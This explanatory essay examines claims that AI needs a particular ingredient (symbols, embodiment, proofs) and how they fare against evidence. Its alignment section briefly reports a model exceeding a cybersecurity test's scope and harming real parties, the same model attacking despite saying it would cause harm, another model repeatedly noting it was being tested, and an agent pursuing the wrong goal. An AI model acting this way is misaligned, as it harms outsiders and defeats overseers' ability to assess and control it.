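# Claims that AI requires one particular ingredient, and what their record says about alignment

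## What it means to say that AI requires an ingredient

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) try to build machines that can do things that otherwise take human intelligence. They have disagreed about how to do this since the field began in the 1950s, and some have argued that only one way can work. They have variously claimed that a machine cannot be intelligent unless it manipulates symbols, has a body, uses fuzzy logic (a logic in which a statement can be partly true), contains an explicit model of causes and effects, or starts out with structure that it did not have to learn. Similar arguments now appear in AI safety, where the goal is to get AI systems to do what people intend. There, the ingredient said to be necessary may be a mathematical proof about the system's behaviour, a complete account of its internal workings, or a particular overall design.

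Each of these is a necessity claim, a claim that no system can reach a stated goal without a stated ingredient. The ingredient can be a method, a structure or a component. Knowing that such a claim was true would be very valuable, because people could stop funding every project that lacked the ingredient and was therefore bound to fail. But people who believe a false necessity claim may reject the approach that works.

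### The logical form

A necessity claim has the form "for every system S, if S reaches goal G, then S has ingredient X." Logicians call X a necessary condition for G. The standard example, also used by Swartz (1997) in *The Concepts of Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Conditions*, is that air is necessary for human life. Air is not sufficient for it, since a room can contain air and no people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* warns that both terms are systematically ambiguous, so it helps to write out the form of a claim before arguing about it.

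People often assert something close to a necessity claim that is a different claim altogether.

| Claim | What it amounts to | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| X is necessary | Every system that reaches G has X | One system that reaches G without X |
| X is sufficient | Every system that has X reaches G | One system that has X and falls short of G |
| X helps | Systems do better with X than they would without it | Fair comparisons in which adding X brings no gain |
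| X is the best route we know | No known approach without X does as well | A known approach without X that does as well or better |

Flying doesn't require flapping wings, since aeroplanes fly without them. Flapping wings aren't sufficient either, since an ostrich can flap its wings but can't fly. We can't conclude from either example whether flapping helps a hummingbird hover, or whether an inventor who had only ever seen birds fly was sensible to start by copying them.

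A claim that AI requires some ingredient X is refuted by a single counterexample, meaning a system that reaches the goal without X. As a pupil says in *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963), a classroom dialogue about how mathematicians deal with awkward cases, "A single counterexample refutes a conjecture as effectively as ten." Fifty successes with X and fifty failures without it cannot establish the claim, because "every system" includes all the systems that nobody has built yet. The same pattern would also appear if X were merely the technique that everyone had practised most. Only a proof that covers every possible system can establish the claim.

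### Neural networks and language models

Most of the systems that now serve as evidence for or against these claims are neural networks. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, which are called neurons after the brain cells that loosely inspired them. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own set of weights, adds up the results and sends a simple function of the sum to the next layer. The weights start out more or less random, so the output is useless at first. A training algorithm then runs the network on many examples, measures the error each time and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. In networks for images, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the early layers may come to detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. The designers choose the layout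 and the training procedure, but they don't write the edge detectors, and they have to find out afterwards what else the network contains.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next in a passage, and it writes by picking one, adding it to the passage and repeating the process. Developers first train it on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. They then train it further on worked examples, on people's judgements of its answers, and on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. Most leading models use a design called the transformer, in which an "attention" mechanism picks out the parts of the input that matter most at each step. Developers also connect models to tools such as a memory, a web browser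 or a computer. A model that uses such tools to pursue goals with little human supervision is called an AI agent.

### Goal, standard and way of having the ingredient

A toy example is the claim that a delivery robot needs a map of the city. This is harder to test than it sounds, because whether a given robot refutes it depends on three things the claim doesn't specify.

Whether an ingredient is required depends partly on the goal. Suppose someone claims that a delivery robot needs a map. If the robot only has to reach the address, a robot that roams the streets reading door numbers until it finds the right one is a counterexample. If it has to get there as fast as a local courier on its first day, the roaming robot is irrelevant. If the goal is guaranteed arrival by noon, even a fast robot with no map and a perfect record is not yet a counterexample, because it could still be late on a future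 delivery. Claims about AI likewise shift between human-level performance, efficient learning and guarantees. A language model that writes as well as a person after training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime is strong evidence about what performance requires, but almost no evidence about what a learner would need to learn from only as much language as a child gets.

The meaning of such a claim also depends on whether the system must reach the goal usually or always. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Claude Mythos 5, a model from the company Anthropic, the task of retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on and switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of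 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. If the goal is to stay within bounds, Mythos 5 reached it in about four runs out of five. It could therefore be a counterexample to the claim that a system needs some ingredient to stay within bounds usually, but not to the claim that it needs that ingredient to do so always.

Test results with no failures would not have changed the second half of that verdict. A model that misbehaves in 7% of runs still has roughly a one in twenty chance of completing 43 independent runs without misbehaving. Testing can lower the plausible failure rate but not to zero, so it is very hard to refute a claim about "always" by pointing to a system that has done well so far.

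A claim that intelligence requires an ingredient can also allow exceptions. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon proposed that intelligence requires the manipulation of symbols, and wrote that "any system" with general intelligence would turn out to be a symbol system. Yet they classed their hypothesis with the germ theory of disease, a law they valued despite its many exceptions. If their hypothesis allows exceptions too, a single counterexample wouldn't refute it, but it would mean only that most intelligent systems have the ingredient.

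The remaining setting is where the ingredient comes from. The manufacturer can load a map into the robot (built in), the robot can put one together from its own journeys (learned), or it can query a map service (supplied from outside). A robot that learned its map is a counterexample to the claim that designers must build the map in, but it supports the claim that there must be a map somewhere.

Language models make it especially hard to decide what S includes. A model may multiply two numbers using only what training left in its weights, or it may send them to a calculator program. The weights may contain no explicit rules for arithmetic, but the calculator does, so whether the second case shows that a machine can do arithmetic without such rules depends on whether the calculator is part of S. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes models from systems. GPT-5 is a model,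 while ChatGPT, which combines several models with web access and other components, is a system. Learned ingredients are also hard to identify. Nobody put them there, so someone has to look inside the network, or infer from its behaviour, to tell whether it has them.

One sentence about a robot can make any of eighteen claims, depending on which of three goals, two standards and three ways of having the ingredient it refers to. A single machine can be a counterexample to several of these claims but not the rest.

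### Widening the definition

Defenders of a claim sometimes respond to a counterexample by redefining a term to exclude it, which Lakatos calls monster-barring. The pupils in his dialogue are discussing the conjecture that for any polyhedron, a solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Then one pupil describes a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it, for which the answer is 4. Another replies that this is a monster, not a polyhedron, and offers a new definition of polyhedron that excludes it.

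A subtler defence concerns a spiky star-shaped solid. Counted as having 12 star-shaped faces, 30 edges and 12 corners, it gives 12 − 30 + 12 = −6. A pupil called Rho insists that the others are misperceiving it and that it really has 60 triangular faces, 90 edges and 32 corners, which gives 32 − 90 + 60 = 2 and turns the counterexample into an example. Lakatos calls this monster-adjustment. It is the closest match to what happens in arguments about AI, where defenders save a necessity claim by widening the definition of the ingredient so that the apparent counterexample contains it.

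Defenders of a required ingredient can protect their claim by widening the definition of the ingredient. Suppose a delivery robot with no stored map finds its way by remembering its last few turns. Someone who claims that such robots need maps can answer that a memory of turns is a kind of map. If the next robot remembers nothing and steers by the sun, they can widen "map" to mean any internal state that guides movement. Every robot that arrives other than by luck then has a map by definition, so the claim is unfalsifiable and can't help a manufacturer decide whether to spend money on maps. A pupil in Lakatos's dialogue sarcastically takes this approach to its limit by proposing to define a polyhedron as anything for which Euler's formula holds. Defenders can also make the claim unfalsifiable by narrowing the goal, for example by saying that whatever the mapless robot did was not *real* delivery.

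Some changes of definition are legitimate. Whether a case refutes a claim depends on what the words mean, as the teacher in the dialogue concedes, and people often discover only when a hard case turns up that they never agreed on a meaning. The teacher himself accepts a counterexample (a solid shaped like a picture frame), discards the conjecture and proposes a narrower one. The new conjecture covers only polyhedra that can be stretched flat once a face is removed, because the original proof had failed at the stretching step. Everyone can see what he has given up, and the picture frame still counts as a polyhedron that breaks the old rule.

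For claims about AI, this suggests holding authors to the definition they gave before the counterexample appeared. It also suggests asking the claim's defender to describe a system, real or imaginary, that would reach the goal without the ingredient. If the defender cannot describe one, the claim is no longer about machines.

### Four verdicts

Once the settings are fixed as far as the author's words allow, a necessity claim falls into one of four categories. It is refuted if some system reaches the stated goal, to the stated standard, without having the ingredient in the stated way. It is true in a weaker form if the strict claim fails or lacks support but good evidence supports a related claim, such as that the ingredient helps, that a narrower goal requires it, or that systems need it but can learn it. It is still open if it is precise enough to test but nobody has produced a counterexample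 or a proof. It is too vague to score if the author left a setting unclear and reasonable interpretations of it give different answers.

A claim can be "still open" even if the argument for it is poor, because no system can be a counterexample until one has reached the goal. A claim can also receive two verdicts at once, typically when a machine has met the author's original goal and the claim's defenders have since adopted a harder one.

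### Alignment and assurance

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its designers or users intend. Definitions of alignment differ in emphasis. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) treats it as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including whether it respects the limits it has been given. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, uses the word for the work of making AI meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and notes that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. A system can behave as intended while pursuing a different goal. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player is supposed to collect a coin. When researchers moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and headed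 for the end of the level. It had learned to play well but had acquired the wrong goal, and nobody could have detected this from its play while the coin stayed in its usual place.

Assurance is justified confidence that a system is aligned or safe, which is different from the system actually being so. The wording follows the US standards institute NIST, whose glossary entry for *security assurance* includes the definition "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. Ji and colleagues organise their whole survey around the same distinction, between "forward alignment", the work of making systems aligned, and "backward alignment", which includes gathering evidence about whether they are. In the same way, people built sound bridges long before anyone could calculate the stresses in them, but an engineer may well need that calculation to promise that a bridge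 will hold before the first lorry crosses it.

The gap is wide for current AI systems. In January 2026 Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's published account, quoted in *igor ivanov's shortform*, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo did not think it had learned much either way. The model may have been well aligned, but those tests could not show it.

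Asking the model does not solve the problem. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the July incident in simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

"Alignment requires formal verification" (a mathematical proof that a system, as modelled, satisfies a written specification) can mean either that no system without such a proof is aligned, or that nobody can be justifiably confident that a system without one is aligned. Many current claims about alignment are plausible only in the second sense, which is often all their defenders intend.

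The two senses also face different counterexamples. An aligned system with no proof behind it would refute the claim that alignment requires proof, but somebody would have to know that the system is aligned, and that already takes assurance. Claims about capability don't have this problem, because anyone can watch a program win at chess. A false claim about alignment can therefore go unrefuted for a long time because nobody can certify the counterexample.

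Refuting the claim about assurance requires showing that other evidence justifies confidence in a system, which depends on how much confidence is enough. Testing will never be sufficient if certainty is required. But if the standard is the level of confidence that regulators accept for a new drug or aircraft, the claim is much weaker, and evidence short of proof could refute it.

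## The claim that intelligence requires symbol manipulation

Early AI programs proved theorems, solved puzzles and played chess by storing statements in a computer's memory and rewriting them according to rules. In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon generalized this method into a hypothesis about intelligence: "A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action."

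### What a physical symbol system is

They define a symbol as a physical pattern, such as an arrangement of charges in a computer's memory. Symbols that stand in some physical relation, for instance side by side, form an expression. The system also has processes that create, copy, change and destroy expressions. A chess program might store "white queen, d4" and replace it with "white queen, d8" when the queen moves.

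An expression designates an object if having the expression lets the system affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. "White queen, d4" designates the queen because the program's choice of move depends on where the queen is. A system interprets an expression if the expression designates a process that the system can then carry out, as when the program reads a stored instruction to list the queen's legal moves and lists them. Newell and Simon also require that any symbol can designate any expression, that expressions last until something changes them, and that the system can hold practically unlimited numbers of them.

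They used "necessary" to mean that any system with general intelligence "will prove upon analysis" to be a physical symbol system. They defined general intelligence as the same scope of intelligence that people show, within some limits of speed and complexity. That makes the goal fairly clear, but they did not say where the symbols have to come from. Few people would have asked in 1976, because programmers wrote the symbols by hand.

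The claim is empty if the computer running a program counts as a symbol system. Nearly every AI program, neural networks included, runs on a general-purpose digital computer, and Newell and Simon thought such computers bore a strong family resemblance to physical symbol systems, so no software could be a counterexample. The reference article *Physical symbol system* describes a similar reading, in which any 0 or 1 in memory counts as a symbol and the hypothesis amounts to the claim that intelligence can be digitised. It quotes the computer scientists David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau, who remark that only a dualist or another kind of "mystic" would then doubt that symbols are sufficient.

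Newell and Simon wrote that their hypothesis goes far beyond the point that a universal computer can run any computation someone specifies, and that it makes "a specific architectural assertion" about intelligent systems. On that reading, thinking has to consist of manipulating symbols, as it does in the chess program.

### Why Newell and Simon thought symbols were necessary

Their main evidence that intelligence requires symbol manipulation came from studies of people. Psychologists had recorded people thinking aloud as they solved problems, then written symbolic programs that modelled their behaviour. Many of the mechanisms in the General Problem Solver, an early AI program, came from such recordings. By 1976 models of this kind dominated research on problem solving and long-term memory, so people appeared to be symbol systems.

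Even if people think by manipulating symbols, we would know only how one species thinks, which is little basis for a claim about every possible machine. The evidence about people is also weaker than it looks. A program that tries the same moves in the same order as a person shows that symbol manipulation could produce the behaviour, but something else could produce it too. And asking people to think aloud selects the part of their thinking that they can put into words, which is the part most likely to look like symbol manipulation.

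The other support for the claim was the lack of competitors. Newell and Simon considered behaviourism, which explains behaviour through learned responses to stimuli, and Gestalt psychology, which emphasises how people perceive wholes. Neither school had shown that its mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks. *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis* (Rosenbloom, 2023) quotes a similar comparison from 1980, in which Newell listed neural networks among the approaches that symbolic AI had far outstripped. The comparison was fair at the time, but it could not rule out an approach that nobody had tried, or one that needed far more data and computing power than anyone then had.

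Newell and Simon called the symbol system hypothesis "an empirical generalization and not a theorem" and said they knew of no way to establish it by logic alone. But they also said rival theories were so vague that it would not be very hard to reinterpret them in terms of information processing and "assimilate them to the symbol system hypothesis". A rival theory could therefore support the hypothesis by failing, or be reinterpreted to fit it.

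### The systematicity argument

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against connectionism, the view that the mind is a neural network that works without structured symbolic expressions. Their argument did not start from anyone's track record.

1. Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". Knowing a language is not like having memorised part of a phrase book, where you can know one line and have no idea about the next. The same goes for thoughts.
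2. Something has to explain why these abilities come together.
3. If the mind builds both thoughts out of the same parts with the same rules, the explanation is easy, because whoever can build one can build the other.
4. A connectionist network represents each thought with a state that has no such parts. Nothing in the architecture stops a network from having one of the two thoughts and lacking the other.
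5. Nobody has another explanation.
6. So thoughts have parts and structure, much as sentences do, and the mind is not a connectionist network.

Fodor and Pylyshyn call the ability in step 1 systematicity. They expected to find it in animals too, and were "prepared to bet" that few creatures could learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but not the reverse.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that something made of neurons can think, since a network could implement a symbol system in the way that transistors implement a word processor. Their argument is about existing minds, so applying it to AI requires the extra premise that an intelligent machine must also be systematic. That premise is easy to grant, because a machine that could understand "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John" would have a weak claim to human-level intelligence.

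The problem is in steps 4 and 5. Step 4 is about what an architecture permits, but a network whose architecture permits gaps may still have none after training. Fodor and Pylyshyn anticipated part of this. They wrote that a connectionist might simply declare that all real networks come without gaps, but would then have to explain what mechanism prevents them, and the "only mechanism that is known" to do so was a symbolic architecture. This is the argument from missing competitors again, and it holds only until someone finds another mechanism.

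*Systematicity redux* sets out a dilemma for connectionists. A network that cannot explain systematicity fails as a theory of the mind, and one that explains it by implementing a symbolic language of thought is not an alternative to such a language. The dilemma is reasonable if we can tell whether a network is implementing symbols without relying on its success as evidence. Otherwise, every network that explains systematicity will be classed as a symbol system simply because it succeeded.

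### Testing networks on new combinations

For decades the argument relied largely on thought experiments about what people can do. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned it into a test they could run on many networks. They invented a small language called SCAN, with 13 words and 20,910 commands, each translating into a fixed sequence of actions. "Jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP. They trained 180 variants of the recurrent network, the type that then dominated machine translation, and varied which commands they held back for the test.

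When they held back a random fifth of the commands for testing, the best network got 99.8% of them right. The network that did best overall still scored about 93% after training on only 4% of the commands. But when they trained networks on commands that needed up to 22 actions and tested them on commands that needed 24 to 48, the best network got only 20.8% right.

The experiment closest to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument tested the command "jump". The training data included "jump" many times, but only on its own, and "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of combination. The networks then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice", and the best one got 1.2% right. When Lake and Baroni did the same with "turn left", the best score was 90.3%. They think the difference arose because the action LTURN appeared throughout the training data, for example in the translation of "walk left", whereas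 JUMP appeared only with the bare word "jump". Adding combined "jump" commands to the training data raised the score gradually, to 38.3% on the remaining commands with eight added and 88.4% with 32.

Even the successes looked odd. One network could translate "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left", a gap that is hard to imagine in a person. This suggests that the network had not learned a general rule for "and".

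In 2017 the systematicity argument was doing well as a prediction about ordinary recurrent networks. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), the same two researchers, Lake and Baroni, reported that a small transformer with about 1.4 million weights and no symbolic components had passed tests of systematic generalization. They had changed the training, giving the network a long stream of miniature languages, each with its own randomly generated grammar, a few worked examples and some new instructions to translate. Because the words meant something different every time, memorising their meanings was no use, and the network had to get better at working out meanings from a few examples and combining them. For SCAN they used a simpler version of this training, which kept swapping the meanings of words.

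| SCAN test | Best recurrent network, 2017 | Specially trained transformer, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Random held-back commands | 99.8% | 99.98% |
| Combinations with "jump", seen only alone | 1.2% | 99.78% |
| Longer action sequences than in training | 20.8% | 0% |

A transformer trained in the ordinary way got fewer than 1% of the "jump" combinations right, so the newer architecture alone was not enough. The special training did not help with longer sequences on SCAN. Lake and Baroni conclude that this training lets a standard network handle new tasks that resemble its practice tasks, but not other kinds of task.

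Lake and Baroni also tested people, which the philosophers had not done. Twenty-five participants saw 14 examples from an invented language in which "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "repeat the last thing three times", and then had to translate ten new instructions. They got 80.7% right, and about a quarter of their mistakes came from treating every word as the name of one circle. People were therefore rather less systematic than step 1 suggests. The network scored 82.4% when its answers were sampled, but this match is less impressive because Lake and Baroni had deliberately mixed human-like mistakes into its training. A more telling result came from the best of ten training runs, which produced a network that scored 100% when it gave its most likely answer each time.

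A defender of symbols could object that the practice languages came from grammars, which are symbolic rules, so the researchers had supplied the ingredient through the training material. This is partly right, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether a network could become systematic from the experience a child has. But nobody had put rules into the finished network, which is enough to show that a network can be systematic without designers building in symbols.

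### Language models

Lake and Baroni added in 2023 that preliminary tests showed systematicity was still a challenge, or at least an open question, for GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Writing software tests roughly the same skill in the models of 2026. A programmer invents a function, gives it a name that has never appeared anywhere and describes it once. The model then has to call it inside loops, combine it with other functions and pass it new inputs, much as the 2017 networks had to do with "jump". If models could not usually manage this, they would be close to useless as programmers.

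This evidence is less controlled than the SCAN results, because nobody has removed similar patterns from the training data. Language models have trained on an enormous number of programs that define a name once and then use it in many combinations. That is fairly close to the special training Lake and Baroni devised, and it may be why ordinary text prediction now produces a skill that their ordinary transformer lacked. Models could therefore still fail on forms of combination that are rare in their training data.

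A correct answer does not show how the model produced it. The model may have learned something that works like a variable in algebra, a slot that any name can fill. Or it may use many overlapping partial patterns that together cover nearly every case, as the 2017 network that failed on "jump right and turn left" seems to have done. To tell the two apart, researchers have to examine the model's internal computations, for instance by changing whatever seems to hold the variable and checking whether the answer changes to match. A clear result would settle what that model had learned, but it would not show that a model without such a mechanism must fail.

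### Saving the hypothesis by redefining symbols

The AI researcher Nils Nilsson defended Newell and Simon's hypothesis in 2007 against four criticisms, which Rosenbloom summarises. Some critics, most famously the roboticist Rodney Brooks, said that symbols in a computer have no connection to the physical world. Nilsson replied that the hypothesis already includes that connection. Others said that brains are not computers, and he replied that the brain is computational. Some said that much intelligent behaviour is mindless, and he replied that mindless constructions yield only mindless behaviour. Critics also said that intelligence needs non-symbolic processing, and Nilsson's answer was to add numbers and make the system a hybrid.

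Adding numbers is sensible, but it gives up part of the original claim, since symbols are no longer enough in practice. An intelligent network that worked with numbers and had no symbols would still be a counterexample to the claim that symbols are necessary. The reply about the brain has a similar gap, because Newell and Simon claimed that intelligent systems are computers of a particular kind.

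By 2023 neural networks worked better on many of the problems that AI researchers cared about, and Rosenbloom accepted that this threatened the claim that intelligence requires symbol manipulation. He responded by redefining a symbol as an atom, meaning something that is distinct from other atoms and does not break down into them. A symbol can still designate something, combine with other symbols or trigger a process, but it no longer has to. A symbol that also carries a number is a hybrid symbol.

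Rosenbloom then works through a small network that turns one word into another. Each input unit is distinct from the others and carries an activation, so it is a hybrid symbol. A link between two units is a structure of two symbols with a weight as its number, and it designates the process of multiplying by that weight. The whole network is therefore a hybrid symbol system. His new hypothesis is that such systems are necessary and sufficient for general intelligent action, which makes neural networks evidence for it. He openly writes of "coopting" their successes.

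This closely resembles Rho's treatment of the spiky solid, where a new way of counting the faces made the counterexample disappear. Calling a network's units symbols gives the network no new abilities, and an engineer who hears that symbols are necessary in this sense learns nothing about what to build. It is hard to think of a program that lacks distinct elements, since memory locations are distinct elements. Rosenbloom's own example of a possible weakness in his hypothesis is that intelligence might depend on quantum effects.

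Rosenbloom avoids the worst version of this move, because he presents his hypothesis as a replacement for Newell and Simon's and does not claim that theirs meant this all along. He says he is sidestepping the question of whether neural networks have or need symbols in the traditional sense, because he cannot see how to resolve it without more evidence. His vocabulary may be useful for comparing designs. But redefining "symbol" to drop most of what Newell and Simon meant by it cannot turn the success of neural networks into support for their 1976 hypothesis.

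### Does tool use vindicate hybrid systems?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for decades that AI should combine neural networks with symbolic programs, an approach called neurosymbolic AI. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, published in April 2026, he declared that Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, had vindicated him. Its source code had leaked, and Marcus pointed to a component of 3,167 lines with 486 branch points, much of it one large block of if-then rules of a kind the founders of AI would have recognised. He counts code interpreters, which let a language model run the programs it writes, as neurosymbolic too, along with AlphaProof, which pairs a neural network with a program that checks proofs. He thinks Claude Code is better than earlier systems because of its symbolic parts, not because of scaling, which means training larger models on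 more data.

He is right that these systems are hybrids in the ordinary sense. An interpreter executes a program exactly, and a language model that calls one benefits from that exactness. This is evidence against the view that symbolic components are a waste of effort. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, told Nature in remarks carried by Scientific American that adding a "more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". His view is hard to reconcile with how developers now build their most useful agents.

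Marcus's causal claim needs more support. Nearly every large program contains many if-then rules, so finding 486 branches in Claude Code does not show that they do the difficult part of its work. One test would be to run the same code with a much weaker language model, then run the original model with much simpler code, and compare how much each change hurts performance. The language model, which is a neural network, also writes the programs that the interpreter runs, and writing a program is itself demanding symbol manipulation.

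The main reply to Marcus came in 2022, before Claude Code. In *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, Browning and LeCun wrote that everyone in deep learning agrees that human-like AI needs to manipulate symbols. They argued that the disagreement is over whether designers must build that ability in or a network can learn it. On this view, an AI system that learned to use a calculator is no more evidence that symbols must be built in than a child who learned to use one. They dismissed as "semantics" the question of whether the code that runs a network makes it a hybrid.

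Marcus answered in Noema, the magazine that had published their essay, that "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid". He said that whether a system uses symbols is a separate question from how it came to have them. He denied ever claiming that symbol manipulation must be innate, and cited his 2001 book, which called learning it unlikely but not impossible. He also accused LeCun of rewriting history. In 2015 LeCun and two colleagues had called for new methods to replace the rule-based manipulation of symbols with operations on large vectors, which suggests that they did not regard symbols as essential.

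The record partly supports Marcus. He was already defending learned hybrids in 2022, so he did not invent that definition to take credit for Claude Code. In a later post he says he has long held that deep learning would need to be supplemented, and developers have supplemented it. But in 2022 he also distinguished systems that start out with symbol manipulation, systems that can acquire it, and systems that cannot acquire all of it even with adequate training, and he thought current deep learning appeared to belong to the third group. His evidence included Minerva, a language model that struggled to multiply four-digit numbers. Marcus (2024), in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, predicted that generative AI "will soon flame out". Less than two years later he called a product with a language model at its core the biggest advance since the language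 model.

His definition also weakens the claim that AI needs hybrid systems. If a network that has learned to manipulate symbols counts as a hybrid, a network that succeeds without outside tools can be one too. The claim then means only that AI needs some sort of symbol manipulation, which Browning and LeCun had already conceded. Tool use supports the bolder claim that neural networks need separate symbolic components only if models cannot do the same work without the tools. Belle and Marcus argue in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* that AI needs more than scaling. They may well be right, but that would not show that symbolic components are what is missing.

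### Scoring the versions

| Version of the claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Designers must build in symbol manipulation for a machine to understand language or write programs | Refuted |
| Designers must build it in for a machine to match the full scope of human intelligence | Still open |
| A neural network cannot combine known words systematically unless designers add symbols | Refuted |
| Any intelligent system has symbols in Newell and Simon's sense, built in or learned | Still open |
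| Any intelligent system is a hybrid symbol system in Rosenbloom's sense | Still open, but almost nothing could refute it |
| Neural networks need separate symbolic tools | True in a weaker form: the tools help |

Newell and Simon listed understanding language and writing programs among the achievements of symbolic AI. Language models did both before developers routinely gave them code interpreters, and nobody had written a grammar or a theory of programming into their weights. The claim that the full scope of human intelligence requires symbol manipulation remains unrefuted only because no machine yet does everything that people do. Little now supports it, since half of the case for it was the poor performance of rival approaches, and those approaches now outperform symbolic AI.

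The tools matter most when every answer must be correct. A network that multiplies using only its weights may be right nearly every time, but a correctly written calculator program is right every time within its range, and people can check why. That is a good reason to connect models to such programs. It doesn't show that a model needs them to be intelligent, since people make mistakes in long multiplication too.

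The version of the claim that allows learned symbols is the closest to what Newell and Simon wrote, and it may yet turn out to be true. When a language model works through a problem in writing, its words are distinct patterns that combine into expressions, and it creates new expressions from old ones. It can also write down a plan and then carry it out, which looks a lot like interpretation. Its text does not meet every one of the 1976 requirements, since a model can take in only a limited amount at once. But the text fits their original definition much better than a single unit in a network does. A convincing counterexample would be a machine that matched people on all kinds of tasks without reasoning in words or other symbols, and whose internal computations, when inspected, contained nothing that worked like symbols.

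## The claim that intelligence requires a body or contact with the physical world

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Rodney Brooks (1990), who led the mobile robot group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that AI researchers had begun with the wrong approach. They had spent thirty years on programs that manipulate symbols and had rarely connected those symbols to anything outside the computer. Brooks proposed the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that to build an intelligent system "it is necessary to have its representations grounded in the physical world."

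Brooks meant this strictly. The system must have sensors and actuators (motors and other parts that act on its surroundings), extract all its knowledge from the sensors, and eventually express all its goals as physical action. Typed input and output are "not physically grounded", so a program that people use through a keyboard doesn't qualify. This makes the hypothesis easier to test than Newell and Simon's claim about symbols, since it is usually obvious whether a machine has a body. Brooks agreed with them that evidence should decide such questions.

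Critics often thought Rodney Brooks opposed internal representations of any kind. He called this criticism invalid in a passage quoted in *Intelligence without Representation*, a later history of his ideas. He rejected both the representation schemes of traditional AI and explicit goals stored inside the machine, but he accepted that a robot could contain "partial models of the world".

### The argument from evolution

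Brooks argues mainly from the timeline of evolution. By his dates, single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, fish 550 million years ago and mammals 250 million years ago. Humans reached roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago, invented writing less than 5,000 years ago and have had expert knowledge for only a few hundred years. He infers that language, reasoning and expertise "are all rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". By this essence he means the ability to move around in a changing environment and sense it well enough to survive and reproduce. Because this ability took most of evolutionary history to develop, he concludes that it must be the hard part and that AI researchers should build it first.

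The argument assumes that the time evolution took to produce an ability measures how hard that ability is. This is doubtful even on Brooks's own dates. More than four fifths of his timeline had passed before the first fish appeared, so most of the time went into getting from simple cells to animals, not into seeing or walking. Evolution also has no goals, so an ability can appear late because few animals would have gained much from it earlier.

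Even if the premise is true, it implies only that reasoning is easy to add to a creature that can already see and move, not that reasoning is impossible without those abilities. The first reasoners also had to evolve with nobody to learn from, whereas AI developers can train a machine on what billions of people have written.

Brooks considers another reading of the same timeline. Evolution sped up once it had symbols and representations, so perhaps symbols were the key invention and AI researchers can skip the early stages. He rejects this because robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his physically grounded ones. Without careful grounding, he says, a robot's symbols will not match its sensors and actuators. This is a good reason to ground a robot's symbols, but it has no obvious bearing on a program that proves theorems, which has no sensors or actuators.

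### How Brooks built robots

Brooks's alternative was the subsumption architecture, in which a robot's control system consists of layers that each connect sensing directly to action. Engineers get the bottom layer working, then add another on top without changing what is already there. His first robot of this kind, Allen, had sonar sensors and odometry, a way of estimating its position from its own movement. It had three layers:

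1. **Avoid things.** Each sonar echo acted as a push away from whatever had reflected it, and the push weakened with the square of the distance. The layer added up the pushes and moved the robot in the resulting direction if the total was strong enough. A separate reflex stopped the robot when something was right in front of it. With this layer alone, Allen sat in the middle of a room until someone approached, then scurried away.
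2. **Wander.** About every ten seconds this layer picked a random direction and combined it with the pushes from obstacles. The result suppressed the output of the bottom layer, which means that it blocked that output and took its place. The stopping reflex carried on as before.
3. **Explore.** This layer looked for distant places with the sonar and suppressed the random direction with a heading towards one of them. Obstacles still pushed Allen off course, so the layer used odometry to see where the robot had actually gone and corrected the heading.

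None of these layers plans the route. Allen appears purposeful because simple behaviours interact with each other and with the room. A later robot, Herbert, took the idea further. It collected empty drink cans from people's desks. Its vision system lined the robot up with a can but sent no message to the arm, which began to reach when its own behaviours detected that the wheels had stopped. Brooks's slogan for this was "the world is its own best model", since it is always up to date and leaves nothing out.

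Robots like Herbert showed that a machine can get around a cluttered office without a central symbolic model. They did very little reasoning, so they are not evidence that a machine needs a body to reason. Brooks admitted that his approach relied on the hope that its ideas would generalise to more sophisticated tasks, just as traditional AI researchers relied on the hope that their reasoning programs would eventually cope with messy environments.

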